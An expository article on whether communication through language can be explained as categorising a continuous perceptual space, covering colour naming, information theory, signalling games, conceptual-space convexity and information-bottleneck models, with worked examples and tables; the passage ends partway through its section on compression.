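# Can communication through language be explained as categorising a continuous perceptual space?

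## What the categorisation account claims

The categorisation account is a theory of how words carry thoughts from one person to another. It starts from the observation that perception is continuous, with colours, pitches and smells shading into one another. Speakers divide this continuum into a small number of categories and attach a word to each. A listener with the same categories and words can then recover roughly what the speaker had in mind, even though the speaker sent very little information. Versions of the idea appear in philosophy, linguistics, psychology and information theory, and researchers have used colour words as their standard test.

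The account sets out to explain how people communicate with a few discrete words when speech is a continuous stream of sound and much of what they talk about also varies continuously. Chen, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete and systematic communication in a continuous signal-meaning space*, give the example of "bark" and "park", which listeners hear as two separate words although their acoustic features form a continuum. Similarly, "red", "orange" and "yellow" divide a continuum of colour. Someone who asks for the red cup leaves out nearly everything they could see about its colour, but the listener usually brings the right cup anyway.

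### Perceptual spaces and categories

A perceptual space is a map in which each point is a possible perception and the distance between two points represents how different the two perceptions seem. Colour space is one example, and *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* lists others that researchers have built for timbre, vowels, odours, gloss and the feel of textures.

The usual choice for colour is CIELAB, a three-dimensional space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976. Its coordinates are L, a and b. Kay and Regier (2003) explain in *Resolving the question of color naming universals* that L is lightness, while a and b define a plane in which the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation. The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them, √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²), so two equally light colours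 that lie 3 units apart on a and 4 units apart on b are 5 units apart.

These distances approximate perceived difference fairly roughly. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, measured the smallest colour differences that eight people could detect. The original 1976 formula matched the measurements poorly, but revised formulas from 1994 and 2000 did much better. People's judgments of large differences also break the rules of straight-line geometry. Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, conclude that colour space still has no generally accepted measure of perceptual distance. Much research on colour naming relies on the 1976 formula, so a finding that depends on exact distances deserves less trust than one that would hold under a somewhat different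 formula.

A category is a region of such a space whose points a person treats alike, and a label is a discrete signal, such as a word, that stands for a category. In *Cognition is categorization*, Harnad (2003) says a creature categorises when it gives the same response to the same kind of input, not just to exactly the same input. To do this, it must ignore differences it can perceive. Harnad illustrates this with Funes, a man in a Borges story who can forget nothing and cannot understand why a dog at one moment should share a name with the same dog at another.

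Ordinary people have less choice about categorising than Funes, because they can tell apart far more stimuli than they can identify. Most viewers can see the difference between two slightly different sizes shown side by side, but can't say which one they are looking at when shown only one. Harnad cites the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can reliably identify only about seven values along a single dimension. A language with a word for every distinguishable shade of grey would be of little use, since nobody could apply the words consistently.

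Categories may also affect how different things look. Harnad describes a pigeon that has learned to peck one key for black and another for white. Shown a series of greys, it shifts gradually from one key to the other. With blue and green, the switch is much more abrupt. Psychologists call this effect categorical perception. Differences of the same physical size look larger across a category boundary than within a category. Harnad regards the basic colour boundaries as inborn, but he also reports an experiment in which people who learned a hard texture-sorting task came to see textures of one kind as more alike. Kay and Regier cite evidence against a purely inborn origin for colour boundaries. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, discriminate colours from memory better across Berinmo boundaries than across English ones, and English speakers show the reverse. The categorisation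 account is compatible with both inborn and learned boundaries, provided that the speaker's and listener's boundaries roughly match.

### How much a label carries

The standard measure of how much information a label carries comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon took the basic problem of communication to be reproducing at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. Choosing among n equally likely alternatives takes log₂(n) bits of information, so a choice between two takes one bit and a choice among four takes two. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem.

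Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before learning Y and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a speaker uses two words equally often. If the listener always hears correctly, the mutual information between the word spoken and the word heard is 1 bit. If the listener mistakes each word for the other 10% of the time, the mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits.

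The simplest perceptual space is a line, where everything can be worked out. For example, a shade of grey can be represented by a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with every value equally likely. The speaker and listener divide the line into the same n equal categories and use the same label for each. The speaker sees a shade and names its category, and the listener guesses the middle of that category. With four categories, a shade of 0.30 falls in the second, which runs from 0.25 to 0.50, so the listener guesses 0.375. With eight categories, the guess is 0.3125.

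All n labels are equally likely, and the shade settles which one the speaker uses, so the mutual information between shade and label is log₂(n) bits. For the error, note that each category has width 1/n and that the true shade is equally likely to lie anywhere in it. The listener's miss, e, therefore ranges evenly from −1/(2n) to 1/(2n). The average of its square is

n × ∫ e² de, taken from −1/(2n) to 1/(2n), which equals 1/(12n²).

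| Categories (n) | Bits in the label | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/192 ≈ 0.0052 | 0.072 |
| 8 | 3 | 1/768 ≈ 0.0013 | 0.036 |

On this account, a few coarse words can be enough because each extra bit removes less error than the one before. An extra bit doubles the number of categories and so quarters the squared error. The first two bits remove about 94% of the squared error a listener would make with no message, and the third removes only about another 5%. Sending the exact shade would take infinitely many bits.

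Communicating with category labels works only if the labels mean the same thing to both people. Suppose the listener has the same four categories but attaches the labels in reverse order, so that the word for the darkest stretch makes the listener think of the lightest. The mutual information between shade and label is still 2 bits, but the mean squared error rises to about 0.318, nearly four times what the listener would get by ignoring the speaker and guessing 0.5 every time. Shannon's measure depends on how reliably labels and shades go together, so it doesn't change when the listener pairs them wrongly.

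### How labels come to be shared

To agree on what their words would stand for, people would already have needed a language. Bertrand Russell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), found it hard to imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" settling what to call a cow.

The philosopher David Lewis offered a solution in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes his model, now known as a signalling game. A sender observes the state of the world but can only produce a sign. A receiver sees only the sign and chooses an act that affects them both. The sender's rule maps states to signs, and the receiver's rule maps signs to acts. In Lewis's example, the sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British army is coming by land and two if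 by sea, and Paul Revere prepares the matching defence. Neither man can do better by changing his own rule while the other keeps his, so the pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium. The code counts as a convention because two lanterns for land and one for sea would have worked just as well.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith give a payoff table with three states and three acts, in which sender and receiver always receive the same amount:

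| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Act 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the three states are equally likely. With a different sign for each state, the receiver can always choose the best act, and the average payoff is 4. With only two signs, the sender has to use one of them for two states, and the best such code earns 3.33. If the sender always produces the same sign, the receiver learns nothing and can expect at most 1.67. Game theorists call using one sign for several states pooling. It is the same thing as categorisation, and here too most of the benefit comes from the first distinction. If the three states are replaced with a continuum, and the payoff shrinks as the receiver's guess moves away from the truth, the game becomes the example of the grey shades.

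Lewis assumed rational players who know a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection can produce the same codes among organisms with little or no psychology. Learning by trial and error or imitating successful neighbours can also produce them. None of these processes requires a prior agreement, but none guarantees a useful code, since a sender who always produces the same sign and a receiver who ignores it are also in equilibrium. Lewis's model also depends on the sender and receiver having a common interest, as the sexton and Revere did, and many speakers and listeners lack one.

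### Colour as the test case

Colour suits this kind of theory unusually well because the space has only three dimensions, and experimenters can print its points on standard chips and show them to people anywhere in the world. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a comparison of colour words in 20 languages. According to CSLI Publications, a doctrine of "random language variation" was popular at the time. Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic colour terms from a stock of eleven categories and acquire those terms in a partly fixed order.

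Kay and Cook recount in *World Color Survey* that anthropologists immediately objected to how Berlin and Kay had gathered their data. They had worked in the San Francisco Bay area, sometimes with a single speaker per language, and all the speakers also knew English. The World Color Survey began in 1976 in response to these objections. Fieldworkers visited speakers of 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, about 24 speakers per language on average, and asked each speaker to name 330 colour chips one at a time. They then asked for the best example of each basic colour term.

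Kay and Regier used the survey to test statistically whether colour terms from different languages cluster together. They placed the centre of each term in CIELAB and added up the distances from each term to its nearest counterpart in every other language. Then they rotated each language's terms around the hue circle by a random angle. This preserved the arrangement of terms within each language but randomised how the languages lined up with each other. In 1,000 of these randomised datasets, the terms were never as tightly clustered as in the real data. Languages still differ a good deal in where they draw colour boundaries and how many they draw. Most languages in the survey, for instance, use a single word for green and blue.

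Picking out one of 330 equally likely chips takes about 8.4 bits, but a word from a vocabulary of eleven terms can carry at most 3.5. Colour words are therefore coarse labels, like those in the grey-scale example. The survey recorded how people named the chips but did not test whether a listener could find a chip from its name, so it is strong evidence about how people divide the space but only indirect evidence about how well they communicate.

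### Three strengths of the claim

That gap matters because defenders of categorisation have held quite different views of how much it explains. The weakest version, the naming claim, is that shared categories in a perceptual space explain how people name perceptual qualities such as colours, pitches and smells. The World Color Survey bears on this claim directly.

The word-meaning claim extends the explanation to words in general. Harnad argues that nearly every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a dictionary stands for a category, and that people had to learn most of these categories. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the things a word covers often have no sensory features in common, and it is hard to say what the sensory appearance of goodness or truth would be. Harnad replies that people learn abstract categories from verbal descriptions, as long as some of the words in a description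 go back to categories they learned through the senses. Even if he is right, the categories that words stand for may not be regions of a space in which distance means dissimilarity.

The strongest version is the communication claim, that matching categories explain communication as a whole. *Signaling* (Smaldino, 2024) gives the example of someone hunting for their keys while a friend who remembers where they are points at the toaster. Recognising a toaster is categorisation, but inferring that the friend is showing where the keys are takes something more. Smaldino notes that people construct meaning partly from shared context and experience. Evidence for the naming claim does not by itself support either of the stronger claims, though both would fail if the naming claim did.

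Five positions on these claims dominate the literature, three of them versions of the categorisation account and two of them rivals:

- Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, treats word meanings as regions of a conceptual space, which extends the idea of a perceptual space to dimensions such as size and force.
- Languages compress perceptions into words, according to Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, and do so with a near-optimal balance between the complexity of the vocabulary and its accuracy.
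- A third version locates the categories in the world, where things fall into clusters that different observers can discover independently and then label.
- The inferential view is that words are partial clues, from which a listener works out what the speaker intends with the help of context.
- Other critics argue that meaning involves things which no amount of perceived similarity could supply, such as what a word refers to and how it figures in reasoning.

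## Word meanings as regions of a conceptual space

Gärdenfors's theory extends the treatment of colour words to language in general. The axes of a conceptual space, which he calls quality dimensions, can be any respects in which things differ, such as hue, weight or position. Each point stands for a possible thing or state, and distance again stands for dissimilarity. Gärdenfors predicts that each word's region will be convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. He and others have argued that convex meanings help people to understand each other.

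### Dimensions, regions and prototypes

Anything with a hue must also have a brightness. Psychologists call dimensions linked in this way integral, and Gärdenfors calls a complete set of them a domain. Colour is the standard example. An adjective such as "red" picks out a region of one domain, while a noun such as "apple" draws on several, including colour, shape, taste and texture. The noun's concept also includes how much each domain matters and which values tend to occur together.

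The usual formula for the distance between two things A and B is

d(A, B) = (Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over the dimensions. With p = 2 this is the straight-line or Euclidean distance of CIELAB. With p = 1 it is the city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension as if one were walking along a grid of streets. Euclidean distance tends to fit people's similarity judgments better for integral dimensions, and city-block distance for dimensions that people can judge separately. Gärdenfors works mostly with Euclidean distance.

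Convexity rules out many possible meanings. A word for all vivid colours would break the rule, because it would cover a strong red and a strong green but not the grey on the straight line between them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a colour word for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. In a space that combines colour with time, a line from an early green thing to a late blue one can pass through points that the word doesn't cover. Convexity offers a reason why nobody uses such a word outside philosophy.

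Psychologists have found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a more typical bird than an eagle, and an eagle is more typical than a chicken. In a conceptual space, the best example, or prototype, is a point near the middle of the category's region. Given a set of prototypes, a simple way to divide up the rest of the space is to assign each point to its nearest prototype, which produces a Voronoi tessellation.

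With Euclidean distance, the cells of a Voronoi tessellation are always convex. A point x is at least as close to prototype a as to prototype b when |x − a|² ≤ |x − b|². After expanding both sides and cancelling |x|², this becomes

2x · (b − a) ≤ |b|² − |a|².

The boundary is therefore straight, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. If two points lie on the same side of it, so does every point between them. The cell around a is the set of points on a's side of every such boundary, so it is convex.

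A person who categorises like this needs to remember only one point for each word and can work out the boundaries from those points. A few examples may be enough to locate a prototype. Learning a new word changes only the neighbouring cells, so a child who learns "orange" has to adjust "red" and "yellow" but not "blue".

### The colour game

Prototypes could be inborn, or people could arrive at them by talking to each other. In 2007 the linguists Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij showed how the second might happen, using a signalling game of the kind that Lewis introduced. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, describe a round of the game as follows:

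1. Nature picks a point in colour space according to some fixed probability distribution.
2. The sender sees the point, but the receiver does not.
3. The sender chooses one of n messages.
4. The receiver hears the message and picks a point in the same colour space.
5. Both players earn more the more similar the receiver's point is to nature's.

Lewis's original game did not assume that some states are more alike than others, so a nearly correct guess was rewarded no more than a badly wrong one. Games that give greater rewards for guesses closer to the true state are called sim-max games, which *Ambiguity is Kinda Good Sometimes* (2015) traces to Jäger.

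If the receiver's point for each message is fixed, the sender does best by choosing, for every colour, the message whose point is most similar to it. Similarity falls with distance, so this is the message with the nearest point, and the sender's categories form a Voronoi tessellation. If the sender's categories are fixed instead, the receiver does best by answering each message with the point that is most similar, on average, to the colours in that category, which is usually near the middle. In a Nash equilibrium both conditions hold, so each category is a Voronoi cell and the receiver's point acts as its prototype.

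The grey-scale example shows how the two sides can pull each other into line. Let there be only two words, and let the players lose the square of the receiver's error. If the receiver begins with badly placed guesses of 0.10 and 0.50, and the players take turns to make their best response, the following happens:

| Receiver's guesses for the two words | Sender's best boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.30 |
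| 0.15 and 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 and 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.225 and 0.725 | 0.475 |
| approaching 0.25 and 0.75 | approaching 0.50 |

The players end up with two equal categories and a prototype in the middle of each, although neither of them started with either.

Jäger and van Rooij proved that an equilibrium exists whenever the colour space is convex and compact (bounded and including its own edges) and the probability and similarity functions are continuous. In *Voronoi Languages*, Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) studied games with infinitely many things to talk about and a limited number of messages. They characterised all the strict equilibria, in which any player who alone changes strategy does worse, and found that the categories are convex. In *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability*, Jäger used evolutionary game theory to show that convex meanings can result from successful habits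 of speech spreading through a population, even if the players are not clever.

This is the best argument for linking convexity to communication, because it explains what convex categories are good for. It leaves open which convex categories people will end up with. It also assumes that the sender and receiver start with the same space and the same sense of similarity. Like Lewis's game, the model has a useless equilibrium in which one word covers everything.

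### Testing convexity on colour words

Jäger (2009), in *Natural color categories are convex sets*, tested the prediction on colour-naming data from the World Color Survey. He first used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Keeping only these dominant features, he then examined the shape of the categories in CIELAB and concluded that the survey supports Gärdenfors's hypothesis for all the languages of the world. Simplifying the data first removes noise, such as a speaker's slips and hesitations, but it could also remove real irregularities in the boundaries.

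Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*. For each language, they labelled each colour chip with the term speakers used most often for it. They then scored each category by dividing the number of chips in it by the number in its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the whole category. A word that covers 20 chips and has a hull of 25 scores 0.8, and a perfectly convex category scores 1. The vocabularies in the survey averaged close to 1.

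Imel and Zaslavsky also rotated each language's categories around the hue circle, as Kay and Regier had done, to produce vocabularies that nobody speaks. These were highly convex too. So convexity seems to be a real feature of colour words, but it does little to explain why languages put their boundaries where they do. A language in which one word ran from the middle of English "yellow" to the middle of English "green" could have equally convex categories.

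### Conversation as a search for a fixpoint

The players in Jäger and van Rooij's game share a colour space. Warglien and Gärdenfors wanted an argument that would also cover people whose spaces differ. They hold that meanings emerge in communication through a "meeting of minds", which happens when two people's representations become compatible enough for the purpose that started the conversation.

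The mathematical counterpart of a meeting of minds is a fixpoint, a point that a function maps to itself (f(x\*) = x\*). In the simplest case, a child points at a toy at position x while an adult looks elsewhere, at y. The adult follows the child's finger, and the pair (x, y) changes step by step until it becomes (x, x). Both are then attending to the same toy, and neither has a reason to look away. Conversations often work similarly. A tourist asking the way to a restaurant may need several rounds of questions, corrections and nods before both people are satisfied. Garrod and Anderson's recordings of pairs finding their way through a maze show the same kind of adjustment.

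Language connects one mind to another in two steps. Let C₁ be the speaker's space, C₂ the hearer's space and L the language. An expression function maps points in C₁ to expressions in L, and an interpretation function maps expressions in L to points in C₂. If the speaker has x₁ in mind and the hearer x₂, an utterance changes the pair (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, y₂), and the hearer's reply changes it to (y₁, y₂). Warglien and Gärdenfors call the function that takes (x₁, x₂) to (y₁, y₂) the semantic reaction function. It acts on the product space C₁ × C₂, where each point describes both people's states of mind.

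They then apply L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem, published in 1910, that any continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has at least one fixpoint. For example, suppose f is a continuous function from the line between 0 and 1 to itself. The difference f(x) − x cannot be negative at 0 or positive at 1, because all values of f lie between 0 and 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some x, and there f(x) = x.

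A continuous reaction function sends nearby points to nearby points. In a space where distance stands for dissimilarity, this means that it preserves similarity, so a slight change in what one person has in mind makes only a slight difference to how the other responds. If the two spaces are compact and convex and the reaction function is continuous, there must be some pair of states that a further exchange would leave unchanged. Warglien and Gärdenfors offer this as an indirect explanation of why concepts are convex. They suggest that concepts have this shape because it makes communication smooth, just as wheels are round because roundness makes transport efficient.

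The explanation has a gap, because Brouwer's theorem requires the whole space to be convex but places no condition on the categories into which people divide it. A square cut into spirals, for example, is still convex as a whole. The shape of a single concept would matter only if the conversation stayed inside that concept, and even then a fixpoint wouldn't require convexity. A crescent isn't convex, but it can be bent into a disc without tearing, so every continuous function from a crescent to itself also has a fixpoint. Warglien and Gärdenfors accept in a footnote that convexity isn't necessary for a fixpoint and that weaker assumptions would do for many purposes. They claim only that convexity and fixpoints are strongly associated.

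### Fixpoints without understanding

A larger difficulty is that two people can reach a fixpoint while misunderstanding each other completely. Let both spaces be the grey scale, and let the reaction function be

(x, y) → (1 − y, 1 − x).

Each person takes the other's "dark" to mean light and "light" to mean dark. The function is continuous and the unit square is compact and convex, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixpoint. A pair (x, y) is a fixpoint whenever x + y = 1, for example when the speaker is thinking of a dark 0.2 and the hearer of a light 0.8. Nothing either of them says will change what the other is thinking of, so by this standard their minds have met.

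Under the same function, two people who both start at 0.3 move to 0.7 after one exchange, return to 0.3 after the next, and alternate forever. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixpoint exists, but not that a conversation will reach it. Fixpoints can also exist without any communication. If two people ignore each other, neither ever changes position, so every pair of states is a fixpoint.

A possible defence is that the two minds' spaces may differ, so 0.2 in one might represent the same shade as 0.8 in the other. But then something outside the fixpoint has to settle whether the shades are the same. If the speaker wants the dark cup and the hearer brings the light one, the conversation has failed.

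Warglien and Gärdenfors concede most of this. They say that speakers at a fixpoint may mean different things and that it is enough for both to believe they understand each other. In one of their examples, a small child who confuses age with height nods when his or her mother says that one person is older than another. The misunderstanding comes to light only when the younger person turns up and is taller. They also mention a 1960 court case in which the parties to a contract had agreed on a delivery of "chicken" but not on what the word meant. In their theory, reality matters because misunderstandings have bad consequences. That is reasonable, but it means that the fixpoint explains only why people stop talking, while the good and bad consequences explain why communication succeeds.

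Continuity is also a problem, because Brouwer's theorem applies only to continuous functions. A speaker with a finite vocabulary can produce only finitely many messages, so the hearer can end up at only finitely many points. The function from speaker to hearer must therefore jump somewhere, unless every message has the same effect. A function with jumps may still have a fixpoint, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. For example, a function on the grey scale that sends every x below 0.5 to 0.75 and every other x to 0.25 has no fixpoint, because it sends 0.75 and 0.25 to each other. If the two results were swapped, so that every x below 0.5 went to 0.25 and every other x went to 0.75, both 0.25 and 0.75 would be fixpoints.

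Warglien and Gärdenfors answer with the simplicial approximation theorem. Joining the prototypes of neighbouring cells with straight lines divides a two-dimensional space into triangles, called a Delaunay triangulation. A word maps a prototype in one person's space to a prototype in the other's. A point inside a triangle maps to a weighted average of the points to which the three corners map. In one dimension, this is like plotting a few points on a graph and connecting them. The resulting function is continuous, and the theorem states that such functions can approximate any continuous function if the triangles are small enough. If the triangles are too large, speakers may have to use more specific categories. They can also combine words, as when a police officer directs someone to the yellow building with a large iron gate to the right of the post office.

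The theorem shows that people could store a continuous mapping between two minds by remembering a finite list of prototypes. But to communicate a particular point inside the triangle between red, orange and brown, the speaker would have to convey its three weights, and the word "red" alone doesn't do that. If the hearer receives only the nearest label, the mapping is discontinuous again.

A weaker guarantee still holds for the jumping function h. Suppose that h never differs by more than ε from some continuous function g. Brouwer's theorem gives g a fixpoint x\*, and since g(x\*) = x\*, a further exchange, which applies h, moves x\* by at most ε. In the two-word example with no fixpoint, the smallest possible ε is 0.25, and a shade of 0.5 moves by exactly that much. With eight equal categories in reversed order, ε falls to 1/16. A larger vocabulary therefore brings people closer to a fixpoint,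 but it does not make the fixpoint any more likely to be one where they understand each other, since the meanings of these eight words are still reversed.

### Whether meanings have to be convex

The most detailed case against convexity is *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, by the philosopher José Hernández-Conde. It examines four reasons Gärdenfors has given for convexity, based on prototypes, mental economy, perception and communication.

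Prototypes, he argues, require only that a region be star-shaped. This means that it has a centre from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside the region. A five-pointed star has this property without being convex, since a line between the tips of two points can pass outside it. If an object O is nearer to prototype P than to any other prototype Q, and A lies between O and P, then

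d(A, Q) ≥ d(O, Q) − d(O, A) ≥ d(O, P) − d(O, A) = d(A, P).

So A belongs with P as well. The argument works for any ordinary measure of distance, but the proof that Voronoi cells are convex works only for Euclidean distance. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment on integral dimensions in which the best-fitting value of p was 1.7, and he shows that cells drawn with this value can be non-convex. The argument from economy doesn't establish convexity either, because remembering prototypes saves just as much effort when the cells around them aren't convex.

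Even with Euclidean distance, the regions may not be convex. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs and only a few foxes might be quicker to call an unfamiliar animal a dog. Hernández-Conde represents this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by a weight that is larger for concepts based on fewer examples. The boundary between two prototypes with different weights is part of a circle, and here it curves into the dog region, so that region is not convex.

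He objects that the argument from communication begs the question. Jäger assumed Euclidean distance, which guarantees convex categories, so the result cannot count as evidence that categories are convex. This is partly right. The game shows that cooperating speakers will sort things by their nearest prototype, but whether the resulting categories are convex depends on how distance works in the space. The objection has less force for colour, where researchers had reasons for using Euclidean distance before anyone thought about convexity, although it matches perception only roughly. In domains where nobody has measured distance, the game gives no support to convexity in particular.

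In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors replies that convexity is an empirical hypothesis and that Hernández-Conde has mistaken it for a requirement. If convexity were guaranteed, it would have no empirical content. Gärdenfors agrees that prototypes imply only star-shaped regions, and says he proposes convexity as a stronger hypothesis because it predicts more. He knows of no psychological data that support weighting concepts by their number of examples.

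He also denies that every category comes from a Voronoi tessellation. He points out that length, weight and temperature have no prototypes, yet "long" and "heavy" stand for convex regions. This makes his position easier to defend but weakens its link with communication. In Jäger and van Rooij's game, categories are convex only because they are Voronoi cells, so the game doesn't explain convex regions that don't come from a Voronoi tessellation.

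They also disagree about particular words. Hernández-Conde notes that an apple has a dip at the stem, so its shape is not convex. Gärdenfors answers that the prediction concerns a space in which each point is an entire shape. If two shapes are both apple shapes, any shape between them should be one too. He admits that nobody can test this directly until someone specifies how the space of shapes is structured. Swans are another proposed counterexample, since they are black or white but not the greys in between. Gärdenfors replies that colour isn't part of what makes something a swan, and that people would also call a yellow one a swan. The reply is plausible for swans, but it needs an independent way of telling which features belong to a concept. Otherwise a defender could drop any feature that turned out not to be convex.

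### Deciding what lies between

A prediction about convexity also depends on what counts as lying between two points. In *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language*, an overview for the *Journal of Cognitive Science*, Gärdenfors (2024) extends the convexity criterion to different classes of words and argues that it makes word meanings easier to learn. He lets the definition of betweenness vary from one class to another. Euclidean or city-block distance works for many words, but colour words and prepositions need polar convexity, which treats direction and distance from a centre separately.

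The preposition "far" shows why. If two places are far from a house on opposite sides of it, the straight line between them passes through the house, so the region far from the house isn't convex in the ordinary sense. In polar terms, the path between them goes round the house at a distance, and every point on it is still far from the house. But using polar terms also makes the imaginary word for all vivid colours acceptable, because the path from a strong red to a strong green runs round the hue circle through other vivid colours and avoids grey. Unless researchers fix the meaning of "between" before they look at the words, a more flexible criterion fits more words because it rules out fewer possible meanings.

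Gärdenfors uses the argument from Brouwer's theorem again, to explain how people know that they mean the same thing by a word. In their earlier paper, he and Warglien claimed less, since they allowed that people at a fixpoint might mean different things. If two people interpret each other's words with the scale reversed, they satisfy the theorem, but a word for the middle of the scale is the only one by which they mean the same thing.

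Words for relatives raise similar questions. Imel and Zaslavsky point to Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States in which grandparents and grandchildren use the same term for each other. Parents lie between the two on a family tree, but the term doesn't apply to them. Gärdenfors could reply that the relevant dimension is the number of generations separating two people, which is two in both directions. That might be right, but it would need evidence other than the word it was meant to explain.

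Most of the good evidence concerns words that belong to a single domain, above all colour. Outside colour, Imel and Zaslavsky cite an experiment by the philosopher Igor Douven, who used people's similarity judgments to construct a space of containers. The items that people considered typical of each category formed mostly convex regions. This extends the evidence to nouns, but only to one aspect of their meaning. Most nouns combine several domains, and correlations between dimensions can then conflict with convexity. For example, children get taller as they get older. With city-block distance, a point lies between two others if it is anywhere in the rectangle that has them at opposite corners. The space between a small two-year-old and a tall twelve-year-old therefore includes a two-year-old as tall as the twelve-year-old. A convex region for "child" has to include this unlikely combination,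 so it loses the connection between age and height that makes the concept informative.

### Convexity and efficiency

Gärdenfors suggested in another 2024 paper that convexity may be "instrumental in facilitating efficient communication of concepts". Imel and Zaslavsky set out to test this. They call a vocabulary efficient if its balance between complexity and accuracy is close to the best possible, and they proved that an efficient vocabulary need not be convex. For example, someone could direct a friend with one word for "go straight", either forward or backward, and another for "turn", either left or right. Neither word is convex, because left and right lie between forward and backward on the circle of directions, but the two words communicate perfectly if all that matters is whether to turn.

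This proof is less damaging to Gärdenfors than it appears. It relies on opposite directions being exactly alike for the speaker, but in a space where distance represents dissimilarity, they should then occupy the same point. Merging each pair of opposite directions into one point, so that forward coincides with backward and left with right, would make the regions for both words convex.

A vocabulary can be perfectly convex and almost useless, because convexity doesn't depend on what people need to talk about. If everything worth mentioning in some environment falls inside one category, a listener learns nothing from the word for it, even if the category is convex. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 perfectly convex ways of dividing the colour chips and found that a large number were highly inefficient. Gärdenfors has acknowledged that convexity may not be sufficient for a natural category.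 The result therefore counts against convexity as a full explanation, but leaves open whether natural categories must be convex.

Only 13% of the real colour vocabularies were more convex than their rotated versions, while 93% were more efficient. The most efficient vocabularies were also mostly convex. Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the convexity of colour words may be a by-product of pressure for efficient communication.

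## Words as efficient compression of perception

Imel and Zaslavsky's measure of efficiency comes from a theory that treats words as compressed perceptions. A word can't convey everything a person sees, so every vocabulary loses information. Some vocabularies lose less than others of the same complexity because they group colours that people find hard to tell apart. Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Terry Regier and Naftali Tishby proposed that the world's languages lose nearly as little as is mathematically possible for their complexity. Their theory uses the information bottleneck (IB), a method that Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999 for compressing one variable while keeping as much as possible of the information it carries about another.

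### The speaker and the listener

In the model that Zaslavsky and colleagues built, a speaker wants to communicate one of the 330 chips in the World Color Survey, but her perception of it is slightly blurred. What she has in mind is therefore a cloud of probability, densest at the chip itself and thinner at colours that look less like it. The cloud is a Gaussian, or bell curve, in CIELAB:

m_c(y) ∝ exp(−‖y − c‖² / 2σ²).

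Here c is the chip, y is any chip on the palette, ‖y − c‖ is the distance between them, and σ is the width of the cloud. The researchers set σ to a distance at which people can comfortably distinguish two colours. They call the whole cloud a meaning.

The speaker chooses a word according to an encoder, q(w|m), which gives the probability that she will use word w for meaning m. The encoder can therefore represent disagreement between speakers. If 70% of a language's speakers use one name for a chip and 30% use another, it gives those names probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

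The listener hears the word and tries to reconstruct the meaning. She is an ideal listener, who knows how speakers use each word and how often they need to express each meaning. Bayes' rule gives her the probability of each meaning given the word, q(m|w), and she takes the weighted average of the meanings:

m̂_w(y) = Σ m(y) q(m|w), summed over all the meanings m.

After hearing "green", for example, the listener has in mind a broad range of colours, covering everything speakers call green. Because she knows the speaker's encoder, she can't swap the meanings of words, as the listener with the reversed grey words did. The model assumes a shared code and provides a way to score it.

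### Complexity and accuracy

The score of a vocabulary is

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;Y),

where lower is better. The complexity, I(M;W), is the number of bits that a word carries about the speaker's meaning. It is zero if one word covers everything and highest if each meaning has a word of its own. The accuracy, I(W;Y), is the number of bits that a word carries about the colour. Accuracy can never exceed complexity, because the word depends on the colour only through the speaker's meaning.

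A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose there are only four shades of grey, and speakers need them equally often. A speaker who sees shade 1 gives it a probability of 80% and gives shade 2 the other 20%. A speaker who sees shade 2 gives it 60%, with 20% each for shades 1 and 3. The probabilities for shades 3 and 4 mirror those for shades 2 and 1.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Expected divergence (bits) |
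|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| One word for 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| One word for 1 and 3, another for 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.95 | 0 |

The two vocabularies with two words are equally complex, but the one that groups neighbouring shades is about four times as accurate. The difference comes entirely from the blur. If speakers saw each shade perfectly, both vocabularies would have an accuracy of 1 bit, and grouping similar shades would score no better than grouping dissimilar ones.

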